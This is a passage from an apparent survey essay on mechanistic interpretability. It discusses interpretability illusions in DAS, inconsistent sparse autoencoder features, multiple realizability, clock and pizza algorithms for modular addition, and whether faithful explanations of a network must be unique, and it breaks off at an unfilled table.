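| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction lies in dimensions that have no effect on the layer's output. There are many of these, because the MLP compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the part doesn't affect where the name movers attend. Removing the disconnected part made little difference in the residual stream, but it eliminated most of the effect in the MLP.

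A network with three hidden values shows how a direction can depend on a part that has no effect. For an input x, the hidden values are (x, 0, x), and

output = 2 × (second value) + (third value) = x

In a network with input x, hidden values (x, 0, x), and an output equal to twice the second value plus the third, only the third value carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is always 0. If we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0) from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had copied the third value. The patch uses the difference between the inputs' first values to change the second value, which then changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the intervention creates the pathway it seems to reveal.

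Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They point out that the same network can be described as copying its input in more than one way. If we use the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as axes, the contributions to the output are

x − x + x = x

This has the same form as the earlier network with P, Q and R. The axes we choose determine whether the network has one active pathway or three, two of which cancel. Makelov and colleagues agree that this is true of their toy network.

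Wu and colleagues also argue that the third value, which both sides accept as a real pathway, would fail the test. Without its disconnected part, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 because the vector is now shorter. Patching along a direction normally involves scaling it to length 1 first. The output is then 5, so the third value passes. However, (1, 1, 0) also passes. The output is a single number, so only one direction affects it, and both vectors reduce to that direction once we remove their disconnected parts. The test is more useful in a real MLP, where hundreds of directions affect the output.

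Their last objection is that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a null result. They note that a preference can fall by half with no practical consequence, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the model starts out far more confident on the name task, where a 46.7% fall in preference takes the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a large effect for a single component.

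For this MLP, the evidence favours Makelov and colleagues. Patching the whole layer doesn't make the model more likely to choose the wrong name. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect can't be evidence of anything the MLP learned. And they think it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating heads contains strong signals that happen to cancel. But this argument is about which description is more plausible, and it assumes that heads and MLP layers are the right units. If we may mix them freely, the case for calling the direction illusory is much weaker.

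Stored facts are closer to what Ramsey and colleagues had in mind, but the evidence that they have separate directions is weaker. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find directions in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL that change one fact, so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed each direction's disconnected part or patched the whole MLP. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only return the source's answer. Earlier researchers had found that small permanent edits to an MLP's weights can also change a fact, even in layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that in many layers these edits are nearly equivalent to activating a dormant direction. Changing one fact at a time is therefore not enough to show that the model stores it separately.

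### Features that change with the random seed

Researchers can also look for directions without choosing a task first. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, usually called features, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. If a network has one set of features, different autoencoders should find roughly the same set.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values between runs. Each run produced a dictionary of about 131,000 features, but the dictionaries shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

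Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes. Smaller dictionaries missed information that larger ones contained. But features in the larger dictionaries were often combinations of simpler ones, such as a feature for Einstein that could be broken down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If one dictionary has a single feature for Einstein and another has only the three simpler ones, the question of which feature caused an output has a different answer in each. The same problem arose with the weights (4, 2), which we could divide in two ways.

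### A map that can fit any algorithm

DAS looks for linear directions, but a network might encode a variable in a more complicated way. More flexible alignments between the network and the algorithm could capture such encodings. However, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an alignment with no limit on its complexity can match any network to any algorithm. Flexible alignments they trained on language models with random weights also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the name task, which those models can't do.

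For example, a small network receives a number from 0 to 3, stores it unchanged, and outputs 1 if the number is at least 2. Someone proposes a strange algorithm for it with two variables, P and W. P is 1 if the number is odd, and W is 1 if P differs from the correct output. The algorithm outputs 1 if P and W differ.

| Stored number | P | W | Algorithm's output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
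| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each combination of P and W corresponds to exactly one stored number, so the table translates in both directions. To copy P from an input of 1 into an input of 0, we change (0, 0) to (1, 0), look up the corresponding number, 3, and store it. The network then outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. All 16 swaps of P and all 16 swaps of W succeed in the same way. The explanation gets a perfect score even though the translation table, not the network, computes whether a number is odd.

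Requiring the alignment to be linear rules out this explanation, because a single stored number has only one direction and we can't split it into P and W. The restriction makes the test somewhat informative again, but only by assuming that networks encode variables linearly. If a network encodes a variable in another way, a linear search may miss it.

A linear alignment can also contribute some of the computation itself. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw linear alignments score higher than the network's own accuracy. It studies a related puzzle, in which patching a learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state. This also happened in the name task, where patching the learned direction in the residual stream had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole stream. On CausalGym, a benchmark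 for such methods, the median score for DAS is two to three times the score for copying the whole state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest has the opposite effect. In the network with hidden values (x, 0, x), copying the whole state from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output by 4. Their formula gives about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) as the direction with the largest effect. Patching along it raises the output by 8.3, to 9.3, while patching the rest of the state would lower it by 4.3. A method that rewards larger effects will tend to choose this direction, even though the third value alone explains how the network copies its input.

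By changing the training objective, they confirmed that it matters. In the last state before the output, standard DAS had far too large an effect. In one example with Qwen2.5-0.5B and film reviews, it moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess across fourteen models. Deeper inside the networks, standard DAS exceeded whole-state patching at most of the places they tested, including some where patching the whole state had no significant effect. Whole-state patching involves no training, so researchers can use it as a simple check on a learned direction. The MLP direction in the name task fails this check.

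## Multiple realizability and higher-level explanations

When either of two pathways could have produced an answer, we could explain the answer by what the pathways have in common and leave open which one was responsible. The explanation for OR would be "A or B wrote the answer". Strand and Oftedal similarly replaced two worm genes with the variable "at least one of these genes is present". Philosophers have argued since the 1960s, mostly using minds and brains as examples, about whether higher-level explanations like these are adequate without the lower-level details.

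### One function, many physical bases

In 1967, Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be the same thing as one kind of brain state, because an octopus can presumably feel pain although its brain is very different from ours. Pain has the same function in both animals. Roughly, damage to the body causes it, and it makes the animal try to escape. In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended the argument to all the sciences above physics.

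*Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective* (Ross, 2020) illustrates Fodor's reasoning with the generalisation that smoking causes lung cancer. To replace this with a law of chemistry, we would need a chemical term for smoking. But different cigarettes contain different carcinogens, so the best translation is a list, "A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ". Fodor thought that a law can't contain a list of unrelated items, and that the list leaves out what the cases have in common. He accepted that each instance of smoking is a chemical event, and objected only to translating the general term "smoking" into chemistry.

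In 1992, Jaegwon Kim drew the opposite conclusion from multiple realizability. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample we have tested is jadeite, we have learned nothing about nephrite, so the results don't support a law about jade. If pain has equally different physical bases, there may be no single law about pain, only separate laws about human pain and octopus pain. Fodor replied that jade is just jadeite or nephrite, whereas the bases of pain also share a function. He added that only experience can show whether laws about that function hold across all of them.

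Kim's worry applies to redundant pathways. If researchers test the claim "A or B copies the right name" only on prompts where A copies it, their results support a claim about A but provide very little evidence about B.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro questioned how often multiple realization occurs. In their view, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design don't count as multiple realization, because the difference in metal doesn't affect how they remove a cork. A double-lever corkscrew and a single-lever one do count, because they remove it in different ways. By this standard, two attention heads that both find the remaining name and copy it would not count, even if their weights are different.

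McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reject the common inference that psychologists can ignore the brain because of multiple realizability. We can play chess with plastic pieces or with coconuts, so no physical property makes something a pawn. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game would learn a lot from noticing that the front-row pieces all have the same shape. Researchers who study a network don't know its rules in advance either, so even if they want a higher-level explanation, they have to examine the parts to find it.

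### Several systems, several occasions or one moment

Putnam's octopus and human are different systems, like two neural networks that learn the same task separately. But one system can perform a function differently on different occasions, as BACKUP does before and after an experimenter removes A, or in two ways at once, as OR does. Redundant pathways always belong to a single system, so arguments about octopuses don't automatically apply to them. Ross notes that we normally see multiple realization only by comparing cases, since each case has one realizer. OR is unusual because a single input is enough to find two realizers.

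It also matters whether each pathway is enough by itself. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, distinguish a task that any of several circuits can perform from one that several pathways can perform only together. Their example of the second kind is how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and only 95 fits both. Here "A or B wrote the answer" would be wrong, because neither pathway could have written it alone. For the first kind, they cite two low-overlap circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small. That example is weaker, because removing either circuit leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task.

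### Why a higher-level cause can explain better

Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target was scarlet, but citing this as the explanation suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson one. "The target was red" is a better explanation because it includes all the detail that makes a difference and no more. Yablo calls this proportionality.

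In an OR of A and B, "A was active" is like "scarlet", because it suggests that the output would have been 0 without A. "A or B was active" is like "red", because the output is 1 exactly when it is true.

James Woodward develops a related idea in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018). Once we know the value of the higher-level variable, lower-level details may make no further difference. We can check this in the toy networks by supposing that at least one part is active and asking whether it matters which.

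| Active parts | OR | BACKUP | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B only | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In OR, it makes no difference which part is active, or whether more than one is. In BACKUP, this matters only if an experimenter forces B to be active alongside A, which never happens in normal use. In SUM, the number of active parts matters, but not which ones they are. *Autonomy generalised*, a paper that builds on Woodward's account, allows for mixed cases like this, in which only some lower-level details become irrelevant. For SUM, the right higher-level variable is the total.

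Woodward also distinguishes causal claims by how easily a change in circumstances would make them false. In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006), he discusses David Lewis's example of a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. Another candidate then has to move elsewhere, and so on, until people meet and have children who would otherwise never have existed. Those children eventually die, so their deaths depend on the letter, but countless small changes would have broken the chain. By contrast, when someone shoots a person at point-blank range, almost no such change would prevent the death.

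This consideration supports "A or B" less strongly than proportionality does. Woodward gives most weight to whether the effect would still follow if the cause occurred in different circumstances. In OR, the output is 1 whenever A is active, whatever happens to B, so the claim about A alone already does well on this test. "A or B" does better only on what would happen without the cause, because the output may still be 1 when A is inactive but is always 0 when both are.

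Michael Strevens, in his 2008 book *Depth*, proposes a procedure for finding the right level of explanation. We start with a detailed set of causes that guarantees the event, and remove or generalise each detail as long as the rest still guarantees it. In OR, we can remove B and keep A, or remove A and keep B. To reach "A or B", we have to generalise, which Strevens allows only if the cases it covers produce the event in causally similar ways. Otherwise we could join any two unrelated explanations with "or". On this view, we can't tell whether "A or B wrote the answer" is a good explanation until we know how A and B work.

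Ross reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Retinitis pigmentosa, an eye disease, can result from any of 75 to 300 gene mutations. Each mutation explains only a small share of cases, but a list of all of them isn't a good explanation either. It leaves open why such different mutations have the same effect, and it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on a list. The same problem arises in the toy networks, where we can make "A or B is active" false only by switching off both parts, but can make it true in three ways, which don't all give the same output in SUM.

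Biologists look instead for a step that all the causes lead to. In retinitis pigmentosa, that step is the death of the light-sensitive cells in the retina. The name task has a similar step, because every head that copies the name adds to the same residual stream. We can therefore cover all these heads without listing them by saying that the stream at the last position makes "Mary" the more likely answer. This explains why any of the heads can produce the answer, but not how they identify Mary.

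How much we gain by moving up a level also depends on what we want to explain. Elliott Sober argued in 1999 that the chemical details always help to explain why a particular smoker got cancer, even if the smoker isn't interested in them. Ross replies that Putnam and Fodor were interested in the general pattern. Suppose A writes the answer on 60 of 100 prompts and B on the other 40. "A or B" explains the model's success on all 100, while A alone explains it on 60. But "A or B" doesn't specify which of them wrote the answer on prompt 17.

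An explanation can also be too abstract. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that accounts like Woodward's can recommend explanations so general that they are almost empty. The explanation "Some part of the network wrote the answer" is true of OR, BACKUP and SUM, but also of every other network that gives an answer.

### Clocks and pizzas

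The best-studied case of different networks performing the same function is modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. The networks they analysed most closely place each number *t* on a circle at the point (cos *wt*, sin *wt*), where *w* is a multiple of 2π/59. According to the researchers, the networks then process these points in one of two ways.

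The "clock" algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points in order to add their angles. For each possible answer *c*, the logit is

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to find out which line it is on. This requires absolute values but no multiplication. The logit is

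pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 1 + 2 and 5 + 10 both make 3, and both algorithms give 3 the highest logit. The clock algorithm gives it a logit of 1 for both sums. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 1 + 2 but only 0.26 for 5 + 10, because 5 and 10 are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre. For 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, the midpoints are exactly at the centre, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish the two sums, even though their answers are 8 and 10.

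Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. Their first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two inputs. In the pizza algorithm, the logits should respond the same way to both, since it uses only the inputs' midpoint. Their second measure, distance irrelevance, is low if the logit of the right answer depends mostly on how far apart the inputs are.

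| | Constant attention ("pizza") | Trained attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the first network's logits. The clock formula still explained 75%, so a fairly good fit doesn't establish which algorithm a network uses.

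The pizza network also contains redundant pathways. With a single circle, it was right only 32.8% of the time. Each circle spaces the numbers differently, so two numbers nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The circles use the same algorithm and agree on many inputs, but they fail on different inputs.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes that clock and pizza are separate algorithms, and finds a single, more abstract procedure in both. Each group of neurons favours answers at regular intervals, such as about every fourth number, and the right answer is the only one that every group favours. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders after several divisions.

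Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't occur naturally. They model the input to each neuron in the first MLP layer as

cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ′)

If φ and φ′ are equal, the neurons together represent the midpoint, as in the pizza algorithm, but if the angles are independent, the neurons keep the two numbers separate. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two angles were usually close with either kind of attention. For the positions where neurons were most active, a statistical distance between the two designs was only about 0.02 to 0.03, where 0 means identical distributions.

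However, some of the difference remains in their own results. The same kind of distance was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference, although the measure doesn't separate every pair of networks. They also report that a few neurons in the networks with trained attention respond directly to the sum of the inputs, as the clock requires. These networks may therefore combine the two methods, a possibility Zhong and colleagues had already raised.

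Whether this is multiple realization depends on the level of description. If the algorithm is described as "combine several periodic signals until one answer remains", every network here uses it. If the description also includes how the network combines the two inputs, there are at least two versions, and they would pass Polger and Shapiro's test because they make some sums harder than others.

Networks with the same algorithm can differ in ways that a description of the algorithm alone would not predict. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed how training distributes the learning signal among the 256 neurons of one layer. The effective number of neurons in use, calculated from their outgoing weights, rose from about 154 to 254, while the researchers' checks still found the same periodic algorithm. Networks that spread the work across more neurons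 coped better when the researchers deleted neurons at random, but those that concentrated it learned subtraction about twice as fast.

### Sharing an algorithm or only an output

Two pathways share an algorithm, at a given level of detail, if the same intermediate steps describe both and the pathways respond the same way when we change those steps. If they just give the same answers on the inputs we have tried, they share only an output. The 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for the copying task appear to share an algorithm, because an internal state copied from one condition works in another.

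How alike two tasks look is a poor guide to whether a model uses the same mechanism for both. Queloz and Beckmann describe Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) proposes a way to test for sharing between circuits that have few components in common. The test involves copying activations from one circuit into another task to see whether they repair the behaviour there, and comparing donor circuits that perform a matching operation with donors that don't. Similar representations would not be enough to pass if the two circuits used them differently.

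The name task gives a simple example of pathways that share only an output. Suppose pathway A adds 3 to the logit of the name that occurs once, and pathway B adds 2 to the logit of whichever name was not mentioned last. The first four rows below cover the usual sentences, in which the repeated name is also the last one mentioned. The fifth row covers "John woke up, and then John met Mary, who gave a drink to".

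| Names in order | Right answer | A chooses | B chooses | Model's answer | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| John, Mary, John | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | John | John | John | John | John |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | John | John | John | John | John |
| John, John, Mary | John | Mary | John | Mary | John | Mary |

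On the first four sentences, the model's answers match OR, so a researcher could reasonably report that A or B supplies the right name. On the fifth sentence, A outweighs B by 3 to 2 and the model gives the wrong name. "A or B wrote the answer" is still true, but it would have been just as true if the model had answered "John". An engineer also couldn't learn from it that removing A would correct the mistake and removing B would not.

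Even 100,000 more sentences of the usual kind wouldn't reveal the problem. But a researcher could find it without thinking of the fifth sentence. If they take the first sentence and change only the model's record of which name came last, B switches from Mary to John and A doesn't, so the pathways use different information. It is hard, though, to know which record to change and to find a way to change it separately.

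A similar difference can go unnoticed in a real model that performs well on tests. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that Eshuijs and colleagues trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. It did this reliably, but some attention heads relied on actors' names that happened to correlate with good or bad reviews in the data. Replacing a name with one linked to the opposite kind of review often reversed the verdict. "The model recognises positive reviews" described its answers well until the names stopped matching the opinions.

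So the higher-level explanation can be faithful, but only at the level it describes and for the inputs on which the pathways agree. In the example above, a better version would be "A and B each supply the right name when the repeated name comes last". This is still simpler than giving both rules, and it shows when we need them. If A and B used the same rule, we could drop the condition about the last name and state that rule, which would also predict the model's mistakes.

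Queloz and Beckmann warn against the "localisation fallacy" of assuming that a model has no sound basis for an answer whenever a circuit known to be sound isn't in use, since another sound circuit may have taken over. This is a good objection to identifying an ability with one circuit, but it doesn't show that the replacement is sound. In the example, B gives the right answer on all five sentences and A on only four, so a researcher who had checked only B would have no reason to trust the model when A determines the answer.

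## Does faithfulness require a unique causal story?

In OR, "A and B are both active" and "A or B is active" are both true, and they differ only in their level of detail. But when two explanations name different parts of a network, most people would expect at least one of them to be wrong. The argument for this expectation goes as follows:

1. A faithful explanation says correctly what caused the output.
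2. Each output has exactly one correct causal account.
3. Explanations that name different parts cannot both be correct.
4. So of several explanations that name different parts, at most one is faithful.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. Premise 2 makes premise 3 plausible, because if there is only one correct account, two different explanations can't both match it. But this assumes that an explanation has to give the whole account. If explanations can be partial, two of them could name different parts of the account and both be correct.

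### Must a faithful explanation name the cause?

Premise 1 seems right because a weaker standard lets in explanations that few people would call faithful. In BACKUP, B gives the right output when we run it alone, but it does nothing in the intact network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore separates two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that it also predicts the model's intermediate values, layer by layer.

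By the second standard, "B carries the input" isn't faithful to BACKUP, because it predicts that B is 1 when B is 0. But an explanation can predict every intermediate value and still be wrong about causes. The table compares three possible rules for B when u = 1.

| Rule for B | B if A = 1 | B if A = 1/2 | B if A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B = u − A | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B is 0 if A equals u, and u otherwise | 0 | 1 | 1 |

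In the intact network, A always equals u, so all three rules correctly predict that B is 0. They disagree only when someone changes A. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation's causal structure to match the model's at every stage, and only interventions can test that.

The main objection to premise 1 is that people ask more than one causal question about a network. For BACKUP, an explanation that includes B correctly answers an engineer who asks how to stop the output, and one that names only A correctly answers someone who asks what produced it.

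Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish three kinds of question, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. We can ask whether some internal activity correlates with refusal, whether changing that activity changes how often the model refuses, or whether a particular change would have made it refuse a specific request that it granted. Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the next. Circuit searches usually measure average effects over many prompts, while premise 1 is about what caused a particular output.

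Joshi and colleagues think that claims about what would have happened on a single prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about components, because an experimenter can run the same prompt again with one component's output changed. It is more convincing for claims about concepts, because the second run shows how the change affected the answer but not whether the changed activity represented "this request is harmful". Premise 1 is therefore reasonable for explanations of particular outputs, as long as we don't apply it to every explanation that researchers call faithful.

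### One set of facts, several descriptions

Premise 2 has better support in neural networks than almost anywhere else, because researchers can read every value in a forward pass and repeat the pass exactly. Two historians who disagree about the cause of a war, by contrast, may both lack crucial evidence.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal explanation of a model's behaviour in terms of the structures it learned. To argue that one exists, they adapt Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true. They reason that neural networks make accurate predictions about new data, so their internal structures probably correspond to something real. Similarly, if a researcher's explanation accurately predicts a network's activity at each layer, and interventions confirm what that activity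 represents, the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that ur-explanations are unique, but their argument never compares two rival explanations. It shows at most that a successful explanation is approximately true, which two different explanations could both be. The argument also assumes that false explanations rarely succeed. Sutter and colleagues found that false explanations can succeed easily, since flexible alignments got perfect scores on networks with random weights. A match at every layer is harder to achieve by accident, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that current statistical tests may be far too weak to establish such a match.

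"Unique" can also mean three things here: that there is one set of facts about what the network computes, including what it would compute under any intervention; that only one description of those facts is correct; or that the evidence can single out one explanation.

In OR, A and B are both 1, and the output is the larger of the two. We can describe this same set of facts correctly in more than one way, either by giving the values of A and B separately or by saying only that at least one of them is active.

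There is also one set of facts about BACKUP, but a researcher may not have the evidence to find the right explanation. Removing A while holding B at its normal value rules out OR, but not the version of BACKUP in which B = u − A. To distinguish the two versions, the researcher has to turn A down halfway, which gives an output of 1.5 in the original and 1 in the other. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can't tell them apart by looking at or weighing them, but we can with a magnet.

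Premise 2 is true if it means that there is one set of facts. But the argument for uniqueness works only if the premise means that there is one correct description, and OR is a counterexample to that claim.

### Partial explanations

The best case for premise 3 comes from explanations that claim to be complete. "Only A mattered" and "only B mattered" can't both be true, and in OR both are false. But "A was active and was enough to produce the output" is true in OR, and so is the same claim about B. Joining the two claims gives a fuller explanation.

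Researchers often imply "only" without writing it. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that researchers write about "the" circuit for the name task, as if there could be just one. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. By this definition, "A carries the input" and "B carries the input" are incompatible, although both are true of OR. The definition works for explanations that claim to identify everything responsible for a behaviour, but it can label partial explanations incompatible even when they don't conflict.

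*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, compares several search methods on the name task by the 15 components that each ranks highest. Three related methods recovered 60–67% of the attention heads in the established circuit. Another method recovered none of them, yet its selection scored 0.89 on a patching test and 1.00 on an ablation test. Twelve of its 15 components were MLP layers. The two kinds of circuit may not be competing explanations, because MLP layers and attention heads could be doing different steps of the same computation. To find out, researchers would have to test what each selection contributes while the other is in place.

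The argument therefore succeeds only for explanations that answer the same question at the same level of detail and claim to be complete.

### One target or many

Even researchers who believe in a single underlying account don't always expect a single best explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to be about the model itself, be falsifiable, give a continuous causal chain, and be ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist. "The pen fell off the desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen" gives a causal chain but isn't ontic, because there is no aether. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" is ontic but leaves out the causal steps.

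These conditions rule out many bad explanations, but more than one good explanation can meet them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on what its readers already understand and what they want to do. Someone who must guarantee a model's safety needs more precision than someone who wants a rough way to steer it. They think there is one ur-explanation, but different people may need different approximations to it.

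Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there is no single true way to divide a network into parts. They point out that a biologist can treat a neuron's firing as one step in a mechanism or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. They recommend judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Leask and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers using sparse autoencoders should choose the dictionary size to suit the task, unless they find a better way to identify basic features.

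The neuron example shows that explanations at different levels can both be correct. It doesn't resolve conflicts between explanations at the same level, such as the two algorithms that Méloux and colleagues fitted to one XOR network. They kept the goal and the way of simplifying the network fixed so that differences in level couldn't explain the disagreement.

Méloux and colleagues consider two responses. One is to accept, as a pragmatist can, several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps us control it. They think this resolves the dispute about the learned MLP direction in the name task, because the direction can be useful for control even if it misrepresents the mechanism. But the direction's usefulness doesn't settle whether the MLP normally supplies the name.

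Other people may want a single explanation because having several incompatible ones doesn't feel like understanding. Méloux and colleagues link this to a psychological need for closure, but that need isn't evidence that only one explanation exists. For people who still want a single explanation, the researchers suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out.

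They also ask whether a unique explanation is possible at all. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network agreed on every possible intervention, little would depend on which one we chose. But a single extra experiment distinguishes OR from BACKUP. Researchers who find two explanations that fit should look for such an experiment before concluding that the choice doesn't matter.

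Researchers who find many circuits also disagree about what to report. Chen, Jin and colleagues call mechanistic explanations "inherently non-canonical" and treat each circuit as one of many valid ways the model does the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat circuits as samples from a class of interchangeable ones, and recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. Combining runs this way would be a mistake if the circuits are separate mechanisms, because it could join pieces of several mechanisms into one that the model doesn't have.

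### Choosing between rivals

When two explanations really do compete, scientists often prefer the one with more "explanatory virtues", such as simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply this approach to neural networks. They start from a real disagreement, in which two groups of researchers studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Of the dozen or so virtues they discuss, they consider three the most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. An explanation is fruitful if it predicts data that weren't available when someone proposed it. It is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

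log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data.

These virtues give sensible results in OR. "Only A carries the input" and "only B carries the input" are equally simple, and both fit the normal outputs. But each wrongly predicts that removing the part it names will reduce the output to 0. "Either part is enough" is slightly more complex, but it predicts the result of every removal. Fruitfulness can therefore justify a longer explanation that includes the redundant part.

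The virtues don't guarantee a single best explanation, though. If a researcher has tested only normal inputs, "only A" and "only B" are still tied, and no measure of simplicity can break the tie because the two explanations differ only in a label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point about models with symmetrical parts. Requiring an explanation to be hard to vary doesn't solve the problem either. That test only compares an explanation with slight variations of itself, so two very different explanations can both pass.

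Simplicity also depends on how we measure it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that researchers obtained a unique set of features from sparse autoencoders by minimising description length instead of the number of active features. That uniqueness comes partly from the choice of measure. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node.

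### Does pluralism allow any convenient story?

If several explanations can be faithful, researchers might choose whichever one they like. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that without a real constraint on faithfulness, any interpretation could fit any circuit. Saying that two networks have the same interpretation would then be meaningless.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that shows how easily this can happen. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. They had run many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some were bound to look significant. *Dead Salmons* gives a similar example in which a simple classifier used the activations of a language model with random weights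 to predict, better than chance, whether film reviews were positive.

A pluralist can avoid this problem by requiring every explanation to declare what would count against it. At a minimum, it should state its variables, the contrast it explains (such as why the answer was "Mary" and not "John"), the inputs it covers, and the interventions under which it should hold. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives this idea a mathematical form. Researchers choose a set of questions about the model, a set of candidate explanations, and a measure of error. The risk of a candidate is then

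risk = average error of its answers over all the questions

Researchers can ask different questions about a network, so no single explanation is correct for every purpose. But once they have made their choices, it is a matter of fact which candidate explanation has the lowest risk. If several candidates tie, researchers should report all of them.

Suppose the real network is BACKUP, u is 1, and the candidates are our three toy networks. The error is the difference between the predicted and real outputs, and every question has equal weight.

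| Questions | Risk of OR | Risk of BACKUP | Risk of SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
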